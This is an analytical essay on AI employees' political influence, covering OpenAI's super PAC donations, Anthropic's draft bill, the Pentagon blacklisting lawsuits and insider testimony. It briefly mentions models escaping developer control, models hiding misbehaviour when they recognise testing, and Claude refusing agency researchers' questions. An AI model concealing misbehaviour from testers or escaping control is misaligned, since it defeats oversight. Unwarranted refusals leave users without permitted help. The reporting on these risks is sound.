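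The donation undermined OpenAI's lobbying. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices would routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wanted. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes him and recounts Lehane's part in setting up the group. So even if staff persuaded OpenAI to support regulation, some lawmakers might not have believed its position had changed.

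OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), posted on 1 June, tried to correct this impression. It said that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside group spoke for the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article about internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the post before it was published. Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, was glad that staff could now show it to congressional aides.

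Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group on Leading the Future's side, had given a different account in May. He told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or its affiliates. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which is the confusion the June post was meant to end.

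The June post did not satisfy everyone. By mid-July, seven employees had together given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that favours stricter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

In September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future the second $25 million because the group had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). This is the best evidence of staff influence at OpenAI, because Brockman himself explained the decision to employees, some of whom had openly criticised the group. But other factors may also explain it. His political spending had attracted bad press and a campaign urging customers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and by September OpenAI was calling for mandatory federal safety rules, which made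 his support for the group look odd.

Meta also retreated, taking back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi treats this as a sign that political power was shifting towards supporters of regulation. If political spending was becoming an embarrassment across the AI industry, Brockman might have withdrawn even if staff had objected less.

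Brockman's withdrawal probably changed very little in the elections. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought its money would have the most effect. Brockman's first $25 million had already helped to fund the group, and nearly all the primaries were over when he cancelled the second. The group spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That included $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who lost his primary for Congress in June. The group still had $30 million after the election, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech*, a Russian news report on a memo by one of its opponents.

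Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost in the November elections. Its largest failure was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost after two linked committees spent a combined $4.8 million to help her. The group still backed dozens of winners because it gave most of its support to candidates who were already expected to win, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays WIRED's analysis.

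It is hard to tell from these results whether voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won almost everywhere. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, but they may have been worried about electricity bills or jobs as well as safety. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that several Democrats in Congress nonetheless read the election as a mandate to act against big technology companies. If other politicians come to believe this too, they will be less afraid of threats from Leading the Future, whatever actually caused its defeats.

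Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First Action, which supports stricter rules for AI and opposes federal pre-emption. Anthropic has given it at least $40 million. Public First Action and its affiliated committees also had mixed results. Several Republicans they supported lost, but they did better with Democrats, including Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who survived a primary challenge in March with the help of more than $1.6 million. In its post-election memo, Public First Action said it planned to make AI a central issue in 2028 and called Leading the Future's results a serious failure, though as a rival it had an interest in saying so.

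Anthropic donated in its own name, so employees who dislike the gift can object to it as company policy. At OpenAI, managers could answer such objections by saying that Brockman was free to spend his own money. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter whom Obsolete quotes, pointed out that a company can claim a "personal" donation when it is useful and disown it when it isn't. If OpenAI's staff did influence the donation, it was because Brockman still had to work with them.

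### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill on AI safety. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and accept independent evaluation. It also set out when the government could stop a model and which state laws the bill would replace.

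Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only after showing that a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report. The catastrophe would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, and it would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and no other agency could halt the model on its own.

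According to Wiblin, this procedure would require the commerce secretary to sign off on the case personally and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department's judgement. Any order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would be enough, because the danger might not count as "present or impending".

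The draft's pre-emption clause covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the Illinois law, which Anthropic had supported and whose signing its representatives had attended three months earlier. The clause was in tension with that support, and equally with Anthropic's $40 million for a group that opposes pre-emption. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicted Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two are compatible if the proposed federal law is strong, but Anthropic's critics thought it was not.

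Outside experts disagreed about how bad Anthropic's draft bill was. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, thought it was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. But he judged the draft weaker than that bill in important ways, because the FRONTIER Act gives regulators much more power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency. thezvi collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than no enforcement at all.

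Bullock and Wiblin both saw a respectable reason for limiting the government's power, which was that hostile officials who could stop dangerous models might use that power against a company they disliked. The Trump administration had barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend two models in June. Wiblin replied that this risk was a reason to leave power with the states. He also thought it would have helped to make a simple change and let state attorneys general take a case to the same court, so that a dangerous model would not escape scrutiny because one cabinet member chose to do nothing.

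Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduced with criticisms. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to pass. He said pre-emption should be "scalpel-like", but that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without it. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He also pointed to improvements, such as letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

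Cimino agreed to rewrite the language on pre-emption so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company is able to shut down its models. He promised less on other points, saying only that Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties, look at stricter incident reporting, and propose rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He did not offer to let states halt a model themselves, which Wiblin considered the most important question in the dispute. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication.

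None of these documents shows that Anthropic's employees brought about the concessions. Cimino answered criticisms that outsiders had made publicly in the previous few days and mentioned no objections from colleagues. thezvi rushed out his first post partly so that employees could start asking questions, and Wiblin urged them to speak up, predicting that the policy team would see reason if the pressure continued. Some employees may well have complained privately, but the concessions follow the outsiders' objections closely enough to be explained without assuming a staff revolt.

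Anthropic's employees also had little chance to intervene earlier. The company had shown the draft to only a few congressional offices, and Wiblin complained that this secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Staff can bargain over a public endorsement, as OpenAI's did, but not over a draft that a lobbyist sends to Capitol Hill without telling them. In this case, a leak to a journalist exposed the draft to objections that internal consultation might have raised.

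Anthropic's draft AI bill had no immediate legal effect because Congress was out of session until after the midterms, and it may never have any. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, and that the Senate was working on a separate bill backed by Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

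### The complaint from Washington

Some officials think staff pressure has made AI companies hard to deal with. Sources told Curi that policymakers are frustrated with companies that switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. One source told her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy". Curi wrote that any deal a company makes may now have to satisfy its top scientists too, and that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempt to settle its dispute with the Pentagon.

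The complaint has some basis, because legislators who were counting on OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill lost it within weeks. A lawmaker who accepts an unpopular compromise to win a company's backing risks losing that backing if the company changes its mind before the vote. After a few such reversals, lawmakers might stop consulting the company, and staff who had gained control of its position would then no longer influence legislation through it.

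But the source is anonymous and close to an administration that has tried to discourage state regulation of AI. From that viewpoint, a company that moves towards the states looks unreliable even if it then stays consistent. Researchers also aren't to blame for every change of position. Anthropic supported the Illinois law and then drafted a bill that would have overridden much of it, and its policy team seems to have done this without prompting from staff. OpenAI sent conflicting signals partly because its president was funding one side while its lobbyists moved towards the other.

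The White House official who called OpenAI an incredible partner pointed to the September accord with Trump. Brockman signed it for OpenAI, so the company's researchers did not prevent a deal, whatever they thought of the administration. But the accord is a weak test of whether the government can rely on OpenAI, because it is voluntary and requires little that researchers worried about safety would oppose.

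Staff can also make a company's promises more dependable if managers consult them first. Google agreed to work on Project Maven without knowing whether its engineers would accept it, and the Pentagon then had to find other suppliers. If Google's managers had asked them beforehand, they might have refused the contract or written narrower terms, but the Pentagon would have known what to expect.

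## What happened when staff took sides between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

Unlike Google with Project Maven, Anthropic wrote limits into its military terms from the start. In early 2026 the US government tried to shut the company out of federal business because it refused to drop two of those limits. Hundreds of employees at its competitors Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side.

### The two limits

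American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

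In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

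These limits existed only as written terms. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not change the model, switch it off or see what the military asked it to do. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label marks a company as a danger to national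 security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

### The government's response

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Congress wrote such laws mainly to guard against foreign sabotage, and Anthropic is the only American company to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

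Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA began ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. Government lawyers later admitted in court that Hegseth's announcement about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

The talks continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

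### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Designation suspended, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
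| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

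The appeals court in Washington used the broader law, which covers suppliers even if they mean no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could get people killed. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too. In Lin's account, the refusals look less alarming, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

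The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In Lin's reading, officials wrongly punished Anthropic for its speech. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court held the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy and followed from its refusal of a contract term. The appeals court's ruling may be the more worrying one for staff who want their companies to resist the government, because it means a company can speak freely and still be blacklisted for keeping a restriction in its contract.

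Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. Until it rules, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their military work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but no court has confirmed that figure.

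### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Anthropic's deadline approached, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which had more than 200 signatures by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes the request in full.

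The letter also said that government officials were bargaining by trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). The signers thought this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood, so they made their own position public.

WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February, and by 10 March there were nearly 900 in total. The 93 were only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's staff, if it still had the roughly 4,000 employees it had the year before.

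Other groups pressed their own employers. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's model. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups wanted the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with the immigration agencies. The demand for disclosure would have appealed to employees with little interest in AI safety, but it made the campaign easier to describe as opposition to the president.

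Sam Altman had said that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models run autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating with the Pentagon and announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the dispute.

### The brief by employees of rival companies

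On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to the case. News outlets reported more than 30 signatories, and Lin counted 37. All signed in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their employers. They filed another brief with the appeals court on 13 March.

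The employees called the designation an "improper and arbitrary use of power" (Business Today, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*, 2026). They thought that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive in science and industry (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, 2026). They also warned that it would discourage the people who understand AI best from openly discussing its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

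It was unusual for employees to sign a court brief supporting a competitor. Their companies stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion, and many signers probably owned shares that would rise. This makes their brief more believable, as resigning does for a warning. But the signers also had an interest in the outcome, because if the government could ruin a company for keeping limits in a contract, no manager at Google or OpenAI would agree to ask for such limits.

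### When does a refusal work?

Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors shows why solidarity across companies matters. In a made-up example, the Pentagon currently buys from company A. An unrestricted model from a leading company is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the same model with limits on its use is worth 90, and having no model is worth 0. Switching suppliers reduces the value by 5.

If two suppliers are equally good, company A achieves nothing by being the only one to refuse the Pentagon an unrestricted model. A's restricted model is worth 90 to the Pentagon, while an unrestricted one from company B is worth 95 (100 minus 5 for switching), so the Pentagon moves to B. If B also refuses, the Pentagon must choose between 90 and nothing, so it accepts the limits.

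Now add company C, which does not join the refusal:

| Companies that refuse | Unrestricted alternative, after switching costs | A's restricted model | What the Pentagon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B willing to sell | 95 | 90 | Switches to B |
| A and B, with no other supplier | None | 90 | Accepts the limits |
| A and B, with C willing to sell a model as good as theirs | 95 | 90 | Switches to C |
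| A and B, with C willing to sell a weaker model worth 80 | 75 | 90 | Accepts the limits |

So a refusal can succeed without every company, as long as it includes every company whose model is good enough to replace A's. In this example, C can break the refusal only if its unrestricted model is worth more than 95 to the Pentagon, which already has an offer worth 90 and would lose 5 by switching. AI models improve quickly, so C may reach that level within a year, and the money from a military contract would help.

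B's managers can work this out too. If they expect C to sell even if B refuses, they will conclude that refusing would lose B the contract without protecting anyone from surveillance. A letter from B's staff can change the managers' minds only if it makes accepting the contract worse for B, for example because good engineers would leave. The letter doesn't have this effect at C if C's employees didn't sign it.

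The real case resembled the table's third row. The letter was for staff at Google and OpenAI, but the Pentagon had also announced in January that it would use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI accepted a deal the same day, so the refusal failed before anyone learned whether Grok could have replaced the other models.

Even when companies refuse together, the government can still retaliate or try to force them to comply. Hegseth had already threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and he could have made the same threat to several companies at once. By blacklisting Anthropic, he also made refusing riskier for the next company. If a second company expects to lose its other government business and some private customers as well, its staff would have to threaten much more damage before its managers would join the first in refusing. The employees' brief therefore mattered to their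 own campaign, because a ruling against the blacklisting would make refusing less risky again.

### Who should decide?

The government's case is better than Trump's and Hegseth's abusive posts made it sound. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws on surveillance and weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers, let alone Google's staff. A general should not have to guess how a supplier will interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance". Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

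He also told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, because weapons developers could not use Claude for what they needed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The limits described in the court papers are much narrower.

The employees could answer that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Lin accepted the same distinction, writing that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. In their brief, the employees objected to the punishment, so they did not need to show that engineers should make military decisions. Amodei argued that the law hasn't caught up with AI, so "lawful" uses may include surveillance that no legislature has ever considered.

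This answer is convincing for Anthropic acting alone, but less so for the joint refusal the letter asked for. A company that tells the government to buy from somebody else leaves the decision with the government only if another capable supplier is willing to sell. If every capable supplier had refused, their staff and managers would have held something close to the veto that Hegseth complained of, at least until Congress passed a law or the Pentagon built its own model. The signers were asking for a veto over only two uses, both of which many voters would probably also oppose. But they can't argue that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere while also asking the other suppliers to refuse.

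### What the staff changed

#### The court rulings

Lin admitted the employees' brief and cited it twice in her March order, first when describing the effects of the government's measures and again in her legal analysis. *sbaumohl's Shortform* notes that in the analysis she used it to support her finding that the measures discouraged public debate. That finding mattered because courts in retaliation cases ask whether the government's conduct would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

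The judge would very likely have ruled the same way without the employees' brief. The strongest evidence against the government came from its own memo and its lawyers' admissions, and other briefs described similar harm. A trade group, ACT | The App Association, filed one of these and claimed that the judge had relied on its concerns. However, the employees testified first-hand, as few others could, that researchers at rival companies felt less free to talk about the dangers of AI.

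The employees had no visible success in Washington. They had argued that the harm from the designation would spread well beyond one company, but the appeals court evidently gave this little weight. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the needs of an army at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

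Warnings about AI can also help the Pentagon's side. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat from advanced models when it urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

#### Other companies' contracts

The letter came before OpenAI's deal, so it could have influenced the terms, but it did not stop the deal. OpenAI published a post about the agreement on 2 March, when criticism from staff, customers and the press was at its height. It is unclear whether staff objections changed any of the contract's wording.

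Google's staff had an ally as senior as Dean, but they still did not stop their company from agreeing to classified work as well. Staff may have won narrower terms in some of these contracts, but they did not get the joint refusal they had asked for.

#### The government's policy

Lin's ruling narrowed the government's measures, but the Pentagon has not dropped its demand for an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Hegseth ordered officials in January to include the clause, and in November Michael was still defending the exclusion of a company that refused it.

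Staff may even have made a compromise harder. Curi did not explain how researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal, but the obvious possibility is that managers who wanted to concede something feared a staff revolt. Any effect staff had is hard to separate from that of the managers' own convictions, because Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

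A leaked memo suggests another way staff may have affected the talks. On 27 February Amodei wrote to his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that many of the public statements about it were lies. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo around 4 March, the day Michael wrote that the two sides were close. Michael later cited the article in the lawsuit. A chief executive who has to keep the trust of worried staff may tell them things that officials would resent reading, but nobody has shown that the leak ended the talks.

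Officials were more flexible when Anthropic had something they wanted. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws. Amodei soon had friendly talks at the White House. The district court noted news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model while the government was still defending the blacklisting in court. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". His department could get a general-purpose model from many vendors, but it probably had few or no other sources for a model like Mythos.

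## How do insiders reach lawmakers and agencies directly?

In the Pentagon dispute, employees put their case to judges in their own names. Insiders can also testify to legislators, support a bill, take a job in government, help write an expert report or give money to candidates. They can do all of this without first changing their employer's position. But lawmakers hear from many people, and little of what they hear becomes law.

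### Testimony and briefings

On 17 September 2024, two people who had left OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Helen Toner had been one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. William Saunders, a former member of the technical staff, gave senators information they could not have read in a published paper. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

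Congress responded slowly. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. In April 2026, two House members were still including whistleblower support in a package of more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The hearing may have had a more lasting effect on Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2024, who invited another former OpenAI researcher to testify two years later.

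#### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. After the Hugging Face breach, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered a job in safety research, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He decided that even this would feel like "being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and now runs a small research nonprofit. Kokotajlo told him he was right to go.

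Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science head, publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought current models posed relatively little risk. It also reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that people in AI companies tend to worry more the more senior they are. If Marks is right,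 lawmakers can't attribute the alarm to junior staff with incomplete information.

Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". House Republican leaders did not change their plans. They had four days in session before the election and meant to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

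Lawmakers mostly used Coxon's warning to promote policies they already wanted. Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for his July bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields. Their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop companies from training any model above a set amount of computing until the department had staff and rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Two weeks is little time to draft all this, and Sanders had been working on legislation before Coxon resigned, though Coxon may have affected the bills' timing and how many people noticed them. Both bills went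 to committees, and neither has become law.

PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported on 17 September that OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. A senator who grew worried that month could have been reacting to Coxon, to the models' behaviour or to both.

Some lawmakers found him too extreme. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. So a witness who fails to convince a legislator of the danger can still strengthen the case for assigning someone to study it.

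Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as the Nobel laureate and former Google employee Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. In private, senators can ask basic questions that they might avoid on camera. One drawback is that outsiders cannot trace what such a briefing changed.

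#### Kokotajlo's two requests

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. He guessed that companies had a 50 per cent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He feared that AI systems would by then be better at hiding misbehaviour, because they increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

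He asked for much more transparency. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and OpenAI had given it six days on the premises. He also asked companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested 10 per cent as an example. The rest could go to safety research and serving customers. To check whether companies that talk about pacing mean it, he suggested looking at whether progress towards automated research slows down.

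The first request has done better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI, to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. This is close to what Kokotajlo asked for, but the Illinois law already included audits and incident reports, so Trahan did not need him to suggest them. A limit on computing for research would have been better evidence of his influence, since few others were asking for it, but it is not among the leading proposals that WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* listed in December.

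#### The New York City Council

Coxon's first prominent testimony was to the New York City Council. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited him to a hearing on 5 October because she wanted to pass a package of AI bills, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

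Coxon told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He said that a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the Council's own ideas, might help in the short term, but that the world needed a slowdown in building frontier models, which no city can bring about.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed to send representatives to answer in public after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Elon Musk's AI company did not send anyone, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. When she asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that the exact percentage did not matter. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But Dwyer also said that companies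 should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep control of them. Being able to quote that statement back to OpenAI is probably more useful to lawmakers than a number would have been.

The Council was also considering separate measures to require outside approval of some AI systems before companies could use them in the city, to let people harmed by AI sue its developers, and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines their reports produce. Menin had chosen the subject before the witnesses spoke, but their testimony gave her a reason to act that the companies could not easily dismiss. She also asked other current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. If they do, information from insiders could keep reaching the Council long after the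 hearing.

Others wanted the Council to consider more ordinary problems. EPIC, a privacy group, urged it to address the harms AI is already causing New Yorkers. Coxon's fame helped determine how the Council used some of its limited time.

### Support for a bill in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of the state and that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

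Staff disagreed with their employers in public. Kokotajlo and Saunders criticised OpenAI's opposition to the bill in August, and on 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and guard against them. The signatories, who would have had to do this work, were contradicting a common industry objection that the bill asked for the impossible.

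Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, as had investors and some prominent academics. The signers could tell him that the rules were workable but could do little about his fear of damaging the state's biggest industry.

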